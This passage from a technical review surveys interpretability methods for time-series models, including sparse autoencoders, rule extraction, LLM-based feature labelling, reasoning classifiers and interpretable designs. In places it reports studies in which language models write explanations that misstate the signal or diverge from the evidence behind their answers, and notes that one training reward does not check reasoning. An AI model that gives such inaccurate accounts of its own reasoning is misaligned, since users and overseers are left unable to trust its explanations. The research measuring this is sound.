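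Two other workshop papers describe similar features in pretrained forecasters. *Finding the Zeitgeist in Time Series Foundation Models* reports sparse features that align with coherent temporal patterns. *TimeSAE* reports that changing individual features in MOMENT changes the model's output in predictable ways. The autoencoder used to find these features reconstructs 79 per cent of the variance.

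### A small forecaster without signs of superposition

The usual reason for using a sparse autoencoder is superposition, the idea that a layer stores more features than it has dimensions. In *Superposition Is Not Necessary* (May 2026), Yıldırım tested for it in PatchTST, a transformer that reads a series in short segments. The tested version had a single layer and did about as well as the published three-layer version on most benchmarks, though noticeably worse on road traffic.

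Yıldırım trained autoencoders with dictionaries half, one and four times the size of the layer under study, which had between 32 and 256 units. If the layer held many overlapping features, a larger dictionary should separate them and preserve the forecasts better. But across eight benchmarks and four forecast lengths, the smallest and largest dictionaries differed by an average of only 0.214 per cent in their effect on the forecast error. Making the ten most active features five times stronger moved the forecasts by an average of 0.031 standard deviations of the data.

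These tests can't rule out superposition, because the larger dictionaries reconstructed the activations more accurately and may have separated features that barely affect these forecasts. The abstract's claim that large parts of the larger dictionaries remained inactive is true only for road traffic. On the other seven benchmarks, at most 7 per cent of the entries were inactive. The shift of 0.03 is also not always negligible. For weather forecasts 96 steps ahead, it was about 15 per cent of the model's average error.

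Yıldırım contrasts these results with the work on pretrained forecasters, but the results don't conflict with Mishra's findings. Chronos is a large model trained on many kinds of series, while each PatchTST model was trained on a single dataset and may have needed only a few features. The studies also measure different things. Mishra reports that an autoencoder finds features with effects, which could happen without superposition, while Yıldırım reports that a small model can forecast well without showing signs of superposition. Mishra's study still needs a measurement of the degradation caused by reconstruction alone, which Yıldırım found was usually below 1 per cent and at most about 3 per cent.

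Yıldırım suggests that medical recordings may require richer representations than standard forecasting benchmarks do.

### Clinical features with a time window

*Temporal Island Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Clinical Time-Series Models* applies the method to networks that predict outcomes such as death from the first 48 hours of intensive care, using more than 130 variables. Its autoencoder, TI-SAE, adds a structure that a clinician can read. Each of its 1,280 features has a short list of variables and up to four time windows of the form

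$$g(t) = \exp\!\left(-\frac{(t-\mu)^2}{2\sigma^2}\right).$$

A window centred on hour 30 with a width $\sigma$ of 4 hours gives hour 34 a weight of 0.61 and hour 42 a weight of 0.01. A feature could therefore represent blood pressure falling around hour 30 while doses of a drug that supports it rise. A second component, the selector, then learns which windows matter for each patient's prediction.

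The study tested TI-SAE on five networks by replacing the events that TI-SAE ranked highest with the same patient's nearest value for the same variable. On four networks, this changed the prediction by an average of 0.043 to 0.097, compared with 0.037 to 0.063 for temporal saliency rescaling, the best earlier method on those networks. On the fifth, the average change was 0.016 for TI-SAE and 0.071 for temporal saliency rescaling. The study attributes TI-SAE's low result to the fifth network's design, which blends information from different variables before TI-SAE can separate it.

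The selector is trained to choose windows whose removal changes the prediction, which gives it an advantage on a removal test. But the same training applied to the network's raw activations scored only 0.038, so the dictionary must also have contributed.

The time windows and the grouping by organ system make the features readable, but removing them barely changed the faithfulness score. Removing the restriction to a few variables lowered that score by 58 to 75 per cent. Without the time windows and grouping, a measure of how well each feature stayed within one organ system fell from 91.9 to 36.9 per cent. The training loss explicitly rewards features that stay within one system. Four clinicians gave a sample of 30 feature labels average ratings between 4.07 and 4.40 out of 5. These ratings suggest that the labels make medical sense, but part of that sense comes from the constraints that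 the researchers imposed.

### Features that look meaningful in random networks

An untrained filter with the arbitrary weights 0.3, −1.2 and 0.8 has activations of 0, 2.7, 0 and 0.7 over the readings 5, 5, 5, 9, 5, 5. Its output is zero on flat stretches and positive on both sides of the spike, so an engineer might well label it "abrupt change". The label would accurately describe the filter's behaviour even though the network had not learned anything.

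Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) found the same problem on a much larger scale in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*. They trained sparse autoencoders on language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and on copies with random weights. They measured how well a short description of each feature predicted where it would be active. For the largest model, the scores for the trained and random versions overlapped. Scores fell close to chance only when the researchers replaced the vector for each word with fresh noise at each occurrence. This suggests that the readable features of the random models came from regularities in the text that the random weights largely preserved.

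Heap and colleagues did separate the trained model from the random ones with a different measure, which calculated how widely each feature's activity spread over different words. In the trained model the spread increased with depth, as one would expect if later layers represent more abstract ideas. In the random models the features stayed tied to one or a few words. A similar check for time series could test whether a feature labelled "level shift" responds to shifts of different sizes, at different heights and in noisy series, or only to one particular run of readings.

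The autoencoder itself can also make features look meaningful. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) kept parts of it at or near their random starting values. These restricted versions scored 0.87 for interpretability and 0.73 for using the features to edit a model's answers, while fully trained ones scored 0.90 and 0.72. In one restricted version, though, the directions were only partly random, because each could move until its cosine similarity with its starting value was 0.8, which leaves room for a similarity of 0.6 with a direction learned from the data. Still, the editing result means that a successful intervention is not enough to show that an autoencoder has found the network's own features.

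An autoencoder can reconstruct activations well without recovering most of the features that produced them. Korznikov and colleagues created artificial activations from 3,200 known features in 100 dimensions, with some features much more common than others. Three of the four types of autoencoder they tested explained about 71 per cent of the variance but recovered only 7 to 9 per cent of the features, almost all of them common ones. The fourth, TopK, which Mishra used, recovered 43 per cent. In a medical recording the rare features may matter most, so an autoencoder could reconstruct most heartbeats well and still miss a dangerous rhythm.

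Another check is to retrain the autoencoder and see whether the same features recur. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (2025) shows that the random starting values affect which features an autoencoder finds, and that features found in only one run are often interpretable too. TI-SAE did fairly well on this check. After retraining, its matched features had an average cosine similarity of 0.72 and shared 77 per cent of their variables. But features can also recur because they reflect regularities in the patients' data, so this check can't replace a comparison with a random network.

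All the experiments with random weights described here used language models, and their results may not carry over fully to signals. Heap and colleagues cite earlier work on chess in which trained networks gave clearly better features than random ones. A simple test for Chronos would be to give the model random weights, train the same autoencoders on its activations, and label the features with the same synthetic series. If about a quarter of the features at encoder layer 11 still got a label, the labels would mostly reflect the synthetic series rather than what Chronos had learned.

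## Turning the network's evidence into sentences

An operator who has to decide whether to stop a machine may have little use for a highlighted plot or a list of feature activations. For *TSXplain*, Munir and colleagues wrote a program that explains each alarm in words. They used fixed rules to compose the explanations because they argued that a neural network writing them would be as opaque as the one being explained.

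### One alarm in words

Suppose a machine's temperature is 20 degrees at all of 50 time steps except step 31, where it is 29, and the network classifies the series as anomalous. The program runs only after the network flags an anomaly. It computes the gradient of the network's output with respect to each reading and finds that the temperature at step 31 has the largest influence.

The program then describes the series with statistics. In blocks of ten readings, the mean is 20.9 in the fourth block and 20 in the others, so the level shift is 0.9. The variance is 7.29 in the fourth block and 0 in the others, which gives a lumpiness of about 8.5. The standard deviation of the whole series is 1.26, and one reading in 50 lies more than three standard deviations from the mean. It also records properties of single points, such as whether a reading is a peak or the highest value in its channel.

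Rules combine the influential points with these statistics, one channel at a time. A novice learns only where to look, such as a temperature anomaly near step 31. An expert also learns that the reading is the highest in its channel, that it lies seven standard deviations above the mean, and that the lumpiness is 8.5.

Finally, the program checks the explanation by replacing the reading at step 31 with a value on the straight line between its neighbours, here 20 degrees, and running the network again. It assigns the explanation high confidence if the prediction flips to normal and low confidence if the prediction stays the same.

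### An easy test to pass

Munir and colleagues ran this check on the 1,511 anomalous test series their network had detected. Replacing only the points named in the explanation flipped 1,104 predictions, or 73 per cent. Replacing one more reading on each side flipped 1,319, or 87.3 per cent.

The wider window allows for small errors in location. If the program had named step 30 and replaced only that reading, the new value would have been 24.5, halfway between the readings of 20 and 29, and the spike would have remained. A three-step window covers steps 29 to 31 and removes the spike, so the prediction flips even though the sentence names the wrong step.

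The test is easy because a single abnormal reading makes each of these series anomalous. Replacing that reading with a straight line makes the series normal by definition, so a good classifier should change its answer. A program that ignored the network and picked the reading furthest from its neighbours would probably also pass most of the time. Munir and colleagues did not report such a comparison, so it is unclear how much the gradient contributed. They do say that the experiment "does not strongly imply causality". An irregular heart rhythm would be a harder case because it can't be found in any single reading.

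Seven experts and six novices also judged the explanations of 20 machine series, agreeing or disagreeing with a few statements about each. Most found the explanations relevant and correct, and most of the experts were satisfied with the reasons given. The share who found them insufficient was 20 per cent among experts and 22.5 per cent among novices. The novices' figure must be a share of their 120 judgements, since 22.5 per cent of six people is not a whole number. The participants could compare a sentence with the plot but not with the network's computation, so their approval shows only that the sentences describe the signals well.

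### Two networks behind the same alarm

One can test whether a sentence describes the network or only the signal by checking whether it changes between two networks that give the same answer for different reasons. For example, a spike detector might raise an alarm when a temperature exceeds the average of its two neighbours by more than 5 degrees, while a heat detector might raise one when any temperature exceeds 25 degrees. Both would raise an alarm for the series with 29 degrees at step 31.

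Both detectors also have their largest gradient at step 31. The statistics are the same because the program computes them from the series without using the network. Interpolation turns off both alarms, so an expert reads the same main reason with the same high confidence for both. But if a machine slowly warmed to 26 degrees, only the heat detector would raise an alarm.

If a network relied on torque instead of temperature, the gradient would point to a different channel, so the sentence would change. In *TSXplain*, the network determines which points the sentence names, but the reasons given for those points come from the signal.

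The flip test doesn't check those reasons. To test the level shift, for example, one could spread the extra 9 degrees evenly over steps 31 to 40, making each 20.9. The level shift is still 0.9, but the lumpiness falls from 8.5 to 0. Neither detector would raise an alarm, so the level shift alone cannot explain why either one flagged the anomalous series, even though it is a correct statistic of that series.

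Researchers can also look for the statistics inside the network. *What Do EEG Foundation Models Capture from Human Brain Signals?* (2026) compares 63 hand-made features, including measures of spectral power, complexity and the relations between channels, with the layers of three networks for brain recordings. A feature found in the layers would be a candidate for the explanation, though the network might not use it.

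Describing a network's evidence in better prose doesn't make the explanation more faithful to the network. *EEG-Xplain* (2026) gives attribution maps of brain recordings to a large language model, which relates them to the functions of brain regions and rhythms and assesses whether they make physiological sense. The framework treats that assessment as supplementary evidence that the attributions are valid. But the language model works from the map, not the network that produced it, and a map can make physiological sense without accurately showing what the network used.

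Munir and colleagues also mention that their rules and statistics suit one task, so somebody has to choose new ones for another task.

### Rules that predict the network's answers

Mozolewski, Bobek and Nalepa (2025), in *Explaining Time Series Classifiers with PHAR*, turn attributions into rules that make predictions of their own. The input is a series, the network's prediction, and attributions from a method such as SHAP or LIME. PHAR selects the most important time steps and channels and looks for ranges within which their values can vary without changing the prediction. It then writes a rule of the form

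$$\text{IF } x_c^{(t)} \in (l, h] \text{ THEN class } \hat y,$$

where $x_c^{(t)}$ is the reading of channel $c$ at time $t$. Each rule comes with its coverage, the share of series that meet the condition, and its confidence, the share of those for which the conclusion holds.

In the example, the rule might be that a temperature between 25 and 35 degrees at step 31 means an anomaly. This rule includes a threshold, which *TSXplain* doesn't give, and anyone can check the rule on new series. But if only this temperature changes, both detectors change their prediction at exactly 25 degrees, so this rule is also the same for both.

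A longer rule could distinguish the two detectors, because only the spike detector also requires the temperature at step 30 to stay below 28. A higher reading there would make step 31 stand out too little. But a rule made of separate ranges cannot express a comparison between readings. A series with 27 degrees at step 30, 26 at step 31 and 20 at step 32 meets both conditions, yet the spike detector does not activate. If the data contain enough such series, the rule's confidence will fall and reveal the problem.

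Rules tied to a time step also cover few cases when events can occur anywhere. If anomalies are equally likely at any of the 50 steps, in either temperature or torque, a rule about temperature at step 31 applies to about one anomaly in a hundred. Mozolewski and colleagues describe a 2024 method by Mekonnen and others that avoids this by first detecting events such as trends and extremes, then building rules from them.

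Different attribution methods can produce conflicting rules for the same prediction. PHAR merges these rules, for example by taking their union or weighting them, and chooses one rule per series based on coverage, confidence and length. This is convenient for the reader but hides the conflict, which might have been a sign that one of the methods was wrong.

Mozolewski and colleagues report that PHAR performs comparably on datasets from a standard archive to Anchor, an older method that searches for rules directly. They also report that PHAR handles long series better and explains more of them. They criticise TSProto, a related method by Bobek and Nalepa, because its SHAP values show which regions may matter but not how the model uses them. This objection partly applies to PHAR, which starts from the same kind of values. PHAR's rules are tied more closely to the network than the statistics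 in *TSXplain* are, because the network's predictions set the rules' ranges. The rules still only approximate the network, unlike the formula of a temporal-logic classifier, which computes the prediction itself.

### Asking a language model to name a hidden feature

Another approach is to name features inside the network. A sparse autoencoder can supply thousands of them, too many for people to label by hand. *Glyph* (2026), a system for clinical data, labels them with a language model. For each feature, it picks 20 patient samples at random from the top quarter of the positive activations and adds 20 in which the feature is inactive or nearly so. The language model compares the two groups and writes one sentence about what characterises the first. It then uses that sentence to sort a shuffled set of samples into the two groups.

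*CADENCE* (2026) does something similar for an ECG network. It gives a language model the stretches of waveform that most activate a feature and summaries of their shape, but no text from the machine's diagnostic report, which might supply a ready-made label. The model writes a description of the feature, then uses only that description to predict the feature's activations on other recordings. The score is the rank correlation between the predicted and actual activations.

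What a score means depends on the mix of samples in the test. In *Glyph*, half the samples belong to each group, so guessing gives 50 per cent. *SAEBench* (2025), a benchmark for autoencoders trained on language models, uses ten random text sequences and four chosen because they activate the feature. If none of the random ones activates it, a judge that always answers "inactive" is right on 10 of the 14 sequences, or 71 per cent, without reading the description.

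A wrong label can also score well. Suppose the spike detector has a hidden feature that measures how far a reading rises above its neighbours, and the heat detector has one that measures how far a reading exceeds 25 degrees. If the machines normally run at about 20 degrees, the series that activate either feature most will contain a tall spike. A language model would probably label both features "temperature spike", and both labels could sort the test series perfectly. A series from a machine that runs steadily at 26 degrees would show that the heat feature's label is wrong, because it activates that feature without any spike.

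Lamsiyah and colleagues consider a feature's description weakly supported if it rests only on selected examples that activate the feature, and moderately supported if it predicts activations on new activating and non-activating examples. Stronger support requires testing the description on difficult negative examples and counterexamples, and showing that it distinguishes the feature from similar ones. For a feature described as "wide QRS complex", the tests would include beats with a tall but narrow QRS complex.

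Even an accurate label describes only when a feature is active, not how it affects the output. *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (2025) therefore tests whether descriptions of language-model features match both the inputs that activate the features and the features' effects on the output. The same test in a forecasting model would be to strengthen a feature labelled "upward trend" and check that the forecast rises. *CADENCE* predicts diagnoses from its named features with a linear model, so each prediction can be split into contributions from each feature. Those contributions explain the linear model, but the ECG network may combine the same features differently.

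The labelling procedure affects the result too. Mishra raised the share of labelled features in Chronos from 15.3 to 17.2 per cent just by improving the labelling program. And a label can predict activations well even if the network has learned nothing, as Heap and colleagues' tests on language models with random weights showed.

### Models that write their own reasoning

A language model can also classify the signal itself and write out its reasoning along with the answer. In *TimeMaster*, Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2025) trained a 3-billion-parameter model to do this from a line plot of the series and a description of the task. The model outputs its reasoning, the class and, optionally, advice such as further medical tests.

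The model first learned to imitate examples written by GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, with about 1,000 examples for each dataset. Then, in reinforcement learning, it wrote five outputs for each series, and training made those with above-average rewards more likely. The reward was 0.1 for the correct format plus 0.9 for the correct class. In some case studies, Zhang and colleagues added a further reward of up to 1 for good advice, as judged by GPT-4o.

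None of these terms checks the reasoning against the signal. If the model describes a regular heartbeat as irregular but still gives the right diagnosis in the right format, it earns the full 1.0. Training on this reward improves the reasoning only to the extent that better reasoning leads to more correct answers.

*TimeMaster* did improve the answers, averaging 75.3 per cent accuracy on six datasets, compared with 65.7 per cent for the best conventional network and 70.2 per cent for GPT-4o when it saw plots and a few examples. (The gains of 14.6 and 7.3 per cent in the abstract are relative, not percentage points.) Both stages of training mattered, since imitation alone gave 32.8 per cent and reinforcement learning alone 41.4. On recordings of human activity, though, the model reached only 63.3 per cent, while a conventional network reached 89.9. Zhang and colleagues call the reasoning expert-like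 based on example outputs, which are much weaker evidence than they have for the accuracy.

The model writes its reasoning before it names the class, so the text can influence the answer. But the model still has the plot as input when it chooses the class, so the answer could come directly from the plot rather than the reasoning.

Sometimes most of the answer comes from a separate classifier rather than the language model's reasoning. *Enhancing LLM Reasoning for Time Series Classification* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2025) presents ReasonTSC, a method in which a language model analyses the trend, cycles, amplitude and outliers of a series. The model also receives a separate classifier's label and confidence, and has to consider alternatives before it decides. With GPT-4o-mini, ReasonTSC averaged 65.8 per cent accuracy on 15 datasets, compared with 33.3 per cent for plain step-by-step reasoning.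 The separate classifier, based on MOMENT, averaged 64.4 per cent alone.

Zhou and colleagues also replaced MOMENT with Chronos, which comes close to the test with two networks. With the same series and language model, the full method's accuracy on one dataset, CBF, rose from 65.3 to 89.3 per cent, closely tracking the two classifiers' own 66.0 and 90.9. An explanation that mentioned only the trend and amplitude would leave out the evidence that mattered most. Stronger language models contributed more. With DeepSeek-R1, average accuracy was 69.1 per cent with MOMENT and 67.3 with Chronos, compared with 64.4 and 61.8 for the classifiers alone.

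*InstructTime++* (Cheng, Tao and colleagues, 2026) uses sentences as part of the input. One program turns statistics of the series into text, an image model captions a plot of the series, and a language model chooses a class from the series and both descriptions. These sentences describe the signal, and the classifier may ignore any of them, but a researcher can delete one and see whether the predicted class changes.

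### Whether the sentences are true of the signal

In *Do Time-Series QA Systems Read the Time Series?*, Chen, Ni and colleagues (2026) tested four language models specialised for answering questions about time series. They kept each question the same but shuffled the series, flattened it to its mean, replaced it with noise, zeros or another series, or left it out.

Two of the models, ChatTS and TimeOmni-VL, recognised patterns about as accurately without the series as with it (59.2 against 59.9 per cent, and 58.9 against 58.4). The series still affected their answers, since removing it changed 30.5 per cent of ChatTS's and 48.0 per cent of TimeOmni-VL's. Accuracy barely changed because right answers turned wrong about as often as wrong ones turned right.

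A model can be right to change its answer when the data are altered. If a question asks which of two series has the larger range, flattening both makes the ranges equal, so the answer should change. Chen and colleagues recomputed the correct answers where they could. When an alteration had changed the correct answer, all four models gave the new answer more often than the old one.

Chen and colleagues also audited the reasoning that two of the models wrote for unaltered series. TimeOmni-1's training was similar to *TimeMaster*'s, with worked examples followed by reinforcement learning. They used a newer language model, GPT-5.6 Sol, to check each claim against the numbers without access to the correct answer, and had people validate its judgements.

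| Share that passed | TimeOmni-1 | TimeOmni-VL |
|---|---|---|
| Single claims that the series supports | 49.4% | 50.1% |
| Outputs whose stated facts pass a strict check | 2.1% | 11.2% |
| Outputs whose key steps follow from the stated facts | 27.3% | 34.3% |
| Outputs whose reasoning agrees with the final answer | 64.0% | 92.2% |

The very low figures in the second row are not so surprising, because an output that makes five claims, each with an even chance of being right, will have all five right only 3 per cent of the time. The last row does not reliably predict the others. In one example, the reasoning included the correct amplitudes, 14 and 7.29, but then the false statement that 7.29 was larger, and the final answer matched this mistake.

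This audit checks sentences against the signal, so it can show that an explanation is false but not that it is faithful. An explanation may describe the temperature correctly even if the temperature had no influence on the answer.

### Whether the answer follows the stated evidence

Gong, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested that influence in *TimeLitmus* by changing the evidence that explanations mention. They gave ten language models a numerical history and a report of an event, such as a road accident, and asked for a prediction with an explanation. In each controlled pair, either the history or the event differed enough to change the correct prediction. The models saw the two versions separately.

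In one pair, a share price had fallen from 100 to 89.8 over 30 days. An analyst then downgraded the share in one version and upgraded it in the other. In its explanations, MiniMax-M3 correctly described the news as negative in the first version and positive in the second, but it predicted a strong fall in both.

Gong and colleagues report a citation rate, the share of pairs in which at least one of the two explanations mentions the factor that changed, and a support rate, the share of those pairs in which both predictions are correct. When the traffic history changed, eight of the ten models cited it in more than 90 per cent of pairs, but no model had a support rate above 21.6 per cent. Claude Sonnet 4.6 cited it in every pair, and its support rate was 11.0 per cent, about what random guessing among the three possible traffic responses would achieve (one pair in nine, or 11.1 per cent).

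The support rate, however, depends on accuracy as well as faithfulness. Suppose a model relies on the traffic speed, mentions it, and changes its prediction when the speed changes, but gets one of the two predictions wrong. Its explanation is faithful, yet the pair counts as unsupported. People who answered a sample of these questions got both predictions right in 46.7 per cent of the traffic pairs, compared with 30.0 per cent for the best model on the same sample. By this measure, more than half of the people's own explanations would also lack support. The gap between citing a factor and predicting correctly therefore doesn't measure how often the explanations were unfaithful.

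Gong and colleagues also trained two of the smaller models on correct predictions with short explanations. The models got better at selecting relevant evidence, but their predictions did not consistently become more responsive to changes in that evidence.

Researchers also disagree more broadly about how to judge written reasoning. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, argue that such reasoning often diverges from the hidden computation behind the answer and is neither necessary nor sufficient for trustworthy interpretability. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that reasoning can be faithful without mentioning a hint that researchers planted in the question. The disagreement depends partly on whether an omission counts as unfaithful. For example, an explanation of an alarm might correctly describe the role of temperature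 but omit the role of pressure. Every statement in it would be true of the network, but an operator who relied on it would check the wrong sensor.

*Walk the Talk?* (2025) offers a way to measure omissions from a model's explanations without requiring correct answers. It changes one concept in a question at a time, measures how much the model's answer changes, and compares that effect with how often the explanations mention the concept. For one medical question, the patient's mental state on arrival had a relatively large effect on the answers of two language models, but their explanations often left it out. Researchers could run the same test on an ECG model by changing the heart rate, QRS width and patient's age one at a time, provided the altered recordings stay realistic.

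## Networks built to reason with named quantities

The methods described so far all explain networks that people trained without planning to explain them. A designer can instead require a network to base its prediction on quantities that already have names. The usual worry is that this loses the accuracy gained from learned features.

### What named features cost in accuracy

Ferfoglia, Silvetti and colleagues (2025), in *Guided by Stars*, compared their interpretable classifier, STELLE, with about twenty others on ten datasets from the UEA archive, a standard collection of multivariate series. They took the others' accuracies from a 2021 benchmark. One of these, DrCIF, uses hand-made features. It grows many decision trees on simple statistics and catch22 features, computed over random intervals of the series, its step-to-step changes and its frequency spectrum (Middlehurst, Rushbrooke and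 colleagues, 2026, *The Multiverse of Time Series Machine Learning*). DrCIF averaged 76 per cent accuracy over the ten datasets, while TapNet, a deep network, averaged 69.

The results are uneven, as five of the datasets show. TapNet, InceptionTime and ResNet are deep networks, and STC compares a series with short example patterns called shapelets.

| Dataset (number of classes) | DrCIF | STC | TapNet | InceptionTime | ResNet | STELLE |
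|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERing (6) | 0.98 | 0.84 | 0.89 | 0.92 | 0.87 | 0.84 |
| Epilepsy (4) | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.96 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.94 |
| HandMovementDirection (4) | 0.46 | 0.35 | 0.32 | 0.42 | 0.35 | 0.27 |
| EthanolConcentration (4) | 0.67 | 0.82 | 0.29 | 0.28 | 0.29 | 0.32 |
| AtrialFibrillation (3) | 0.23 | 0.32 | 0.30 | 0.22 | 0.36 | 0.33 |

On EthanolConcentration, the three deep networks did little better than guessing, while shapelets reached 82 per cent. On AtrialFibrillation, a set of ECGs, all six methods did about as well as guessing, which is unsurprising with only 15 training recordings. None of the ten datasets has more than 275 training series, so the comparison favours methods that don't have to learn their features. Middlehurst and colleagues have since enlarged the archive from 30 problems to 133, some with millions of series, and the ranking may well differ on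 those.

A classifier can also use features that a network learned for another task. *Reverso* (2026) reports 81 per cent accuracy on the 128 single-channel datasets of the UCR archive with a classifier that uses the activations of a forecasting model, which was not retrained. But the classifier also received the mean, standard deviation, minimum and maximum of up to 256 segments of each series, so part of its input was hand-designed.

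The choice of hand-made features often makes no significant difference. In *Statistical comparisons of time-series feature sets on classification tasks*, Henderson and Fulcher (2026) trained the same simple classifier on six feature libraries and 124 single-channel problems. In 85.3 per cent of the pairwise comparisons, neither library was significantly better. The largest library, tsfresh, won most often. catch22 had the lowest average score, even though, according to *Bake off redux*, its designers had chosen its 22 features by testing candidates on UCR datasets.

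A missing feature can still greatly reduce accuracy. On SyntheticControl, the Kats library reached 65.7 per cent accuracy, while the other libraries averaged 98.1 per cent. The classes differ in their trends, and Kats measures how well a straight line fits a series but not the line's slope.

Named features don't make a classifier readable, either. An engineer can check one decision tree, but not the hundreds of trees in a typical forest. *Learning Interpretable Differentiable Logic Networks for Time-Series Classification* (2025) gives an idea of the price. With catch22 features on the EOGHorizontalSignal dataset, a single tree scored 0.417, a random forest 0.580, and a logic network designed to be interpretable 0.525. (The scores average the accuracy over the classes, and each is the best of ten runs on the test data, so all are somewhat flattering.)

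### Predicting the concepts first

A concept bottleneck model first predicts a set of named variables from the input, then predicts the answer from those variables alone. If $x$ is the input, $c$ the concepts and $Y$ the answer, De Felice and colleagues write this as

$$P(Y, c \mid x) = P(Y \mid c)\,P(c \mid x).$$

Training compares both the concepts and the answer with labels, so somebody has to supply a value of every concept for the training series.

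For the machine that can fail from heat, De Felice and colleagues sketch a model with three concepts. A threshold on the temperature gives overheating, a convolutional network estimates thermal stress from the readings so far, another function turns stress into degradation, and a linear layer combines all three. Suppose degradation is a tenth of the stress, and the logit for a failure is

$$z = \text{overheating} + 0.5 \times \text{stress} + 5 \times \text{degradation} - 5.$$

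With overheating at 1 and stress at 6, degradation is 0.6 and the logit is 1 + 3 + 3 − 5 = 2, which gives a failure probability of 88 per cent. The engineer can read each concept's contribution directly. If she knows from the maintenance log that the stress should be 2, she can correct it, which lowers degradation to 0.2, the logit to −2 and the probability to 12 per cent. She couldn't make this kind of correction with an attribution map, because it scores timesteps rather than named quantities.

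A convolutional network still produced the estimate of 6, and the bottleneck doesn't show how the network computed it. But the bottleneck does let the engineer check the estimate directly against a known value.

De Felice and colleagues cite 2020 work by Koh and others as evidence that concept bottlenecks can match the accuracy of unrestricted networks, but that work concerned tasks without a time dimension. For time series, they cite no accuracy results for a concept bottleneck and no tests of whether experts' corrections improve its predictions.

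### Comparing the input with examples

Shapelet models don't need concept labels. A shapelet is a short stretch of signal, usually cut from a training series. The model slides it along a new series, measures its distance from the signal at each position and keeps the smallest distance. It does this for many shapelets and passes the list of distances to an ordinary classifier.

The distance between the shapelet 5, 9, 5 and a stretch of three values is the sum of their squared differences. Over the series 5, 5, 5, 9, 5, 5, the distances at the four positions are 16, 32, 0 and 32, so the smallest is 0. For the step 5, 5, 5, 9, 9, 9 and the dip 5, 5, 5, 1, 5, 5, the smallest is 16. A rule such as "smallest distance below 8" therefore separates the spike from the step and the dip, which the small convolutional filter with pooling could not do. The engineer can also plot the shapelet next to the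 matching stretch to see which shape the rule detects.

She might still misread the plot, because it shows the example but not how far a signal may depart from it, or in which direction. A taller spike, 5, 13, 5, also has a distance of 16, so the rule would treat it like a flat line unless the model rescales each stretch before comparing. Middlehurst and colleagues add that shapelets for multivariate data typically come from one channel, so a single shapelet can't represent a rise in temperature that coincides with a fall in torque.

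STC, the shapelet classifier in the table, averaged 74 per cent on the ten datasets, slightly below DrCIF and above TapNet. There is less evidence about its explanations. Pandey and colleagues observe that pattern-based models like this are well suited to qualitative assessment but hard to benchmark.

Prototype networks learn their examples during training instead of cutting them from the data, and they usually measure similarity between learned activations rather than raw readings. De Felice and colleagues object that the reader then can't tell why the network rates a series as similar to a prototype. For example, in CoLaX, the method that explains other networks through context-dependent segments, Zhang and colleagues pull each prototype towards the stretches of signal that activate it most, which should make it recognisable. But the prototype goes through another encoder before it is compared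 with the input, so the comparison doesn't use the curve an engineer would plot.

### Formulas about time

Signal temporal logic is a formal language for statements about when a signal meets a condition. Each formula has a robustness, a number that is positive when the signal satisfies the formula and negative when it doesn't, and whose size measures the margin. For the condition "temperature above 25 degrees", the two most common operators give

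$$\rho_{\text{eventually}} = \max_{a \le t \le b}(x_t - 25),\qquad \rho_{\text{always}} = \min_{a \le t \le b}(x_t - 25).$$

Suppose again that the temperature is 20 degrees at every step except step 31, where it is 29. Over steps 26 to 35, the formula "eventually above 25" has a robustness of 4, and "above 25 for all ten steps" has a robustness of −5. The two formulas distinguish a brief spike from lasting heat, and each is easy to state in a sentence.

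In earlier temporal-logic classifiers, a program searches for a formula that separates the classes, and evaluating that formula is the classification. STELLE works differently:

1. A program generates random formulas of limited size and keeps those that respond differently from the ones it already has. No expert chooses or labels them.
2. For a new series, STELLE measures how closely the series matches each formula and how unusual its robustness would be in the other classes. If the robustness is 4, and series from another class average −4 with a standard deviation of 2, the second measure is 8/2 = 4.
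3. It multiplies the two measures and passes the products to a small neural network, which predicts the class.
4. To explain the prediction, it scores the products with integrated gradients and selects the most relevant formulas. It then adjusts their thresholds, simplifies them and joins them with "and".

One explanation for the ERing dataset is that channel 1 reaches at least 2.156 at some point between steps 30 and 40. Ferfoglia and colleagues consider such rules accessible to people without domain expertise. The wording is easy to follow, but the reader still needs to know what channel 1 measures and why 2.156 matters.

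STELLE averaged 64 per cent accuracy on the ten datasets, five points below TapNet and twelve below DrCIF. It scored 27 per cent on HandMovementDirection, where the other methods averaged 37 per cent, and 32 per cent on EthanolConcentration, where they averaged 49 per cent. Ferfoglia and colleagues nevertheless call its accuracy on these two datasets competitive.

They tested the explanations on three datasets, chosen because STELLE could process them quickly. For each explained series, they counted how many training series from other classes the formula rejected. Every formula rejected all of them, even when STELLE had misclassified the explained series. This result is less impressive than it sounds because the program tunes the thresholds to separate the series from the other classes. The test also doesn't check whether the formula accepts other series of the same class, so a formula that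 fits only one recording could get a perfect score.

The length of a formula could help a reader spot wrong predictions on BasicMotions, but not on Epilepsy. On BasicMotions, formulas for the predicted class averaged 9 symbols when the prediction was right and 19 when it was wrong. On Epilepsy, the averages were 9.2 and 9.7.

STELLE also combines explanations of single series into a formula for each class. On BasicMotions, these formulas held for only half of the series in their class, although the classifier was 96 per cent accurate. On Epilepsy, they held for 74.6 per cent and averaged 102 symbols, a length few people could read.

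### Exact sums and learned codes

TimeSliver, whose attributions did well in the earlier tests, makes the accounting exact without naming the quantities. Pandey and colleagues divide a series into overlapping segments. For each segment $k$, the model records the share $Z_{ki}$ of readings in each band of values $i$, and the output $Q_{kj}$ of each learned filter $j$. It multiplies and adds these over all segments, and a linear layer with weights $W_{ij}$ produces the logit. Apart from a constant,

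$$z = \sum_k \Big(\sum_{i,j} W_{ij}\, Z_{ki}\, Q_{kj}\Big).$$

The part in brackets is what segment $k$ adds to the logit, and calculating it doesn't require choosing a baseline or removing anything. If a segment has 40 per cent of its readings in the highest band, a filter output of 5 and a weight of 1.5, that combination adds 0.4 × 5 × 1.5 = 3 to the logit. This tells the reader that the segment contained high readings, but the filter output of 5 still doesn't correspond to a named quantity.

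Pandey and colleagues report accuracy within 2 per cent of the best methods on 26 UEA datasets. Their comparison differs from that of Ferfoglia and colleagues, so the figures aren't exactly comparable, but a network seems to lose little accuracy when it is built to show exactly where its evidence lies, and more when it must also show what that evidence means.

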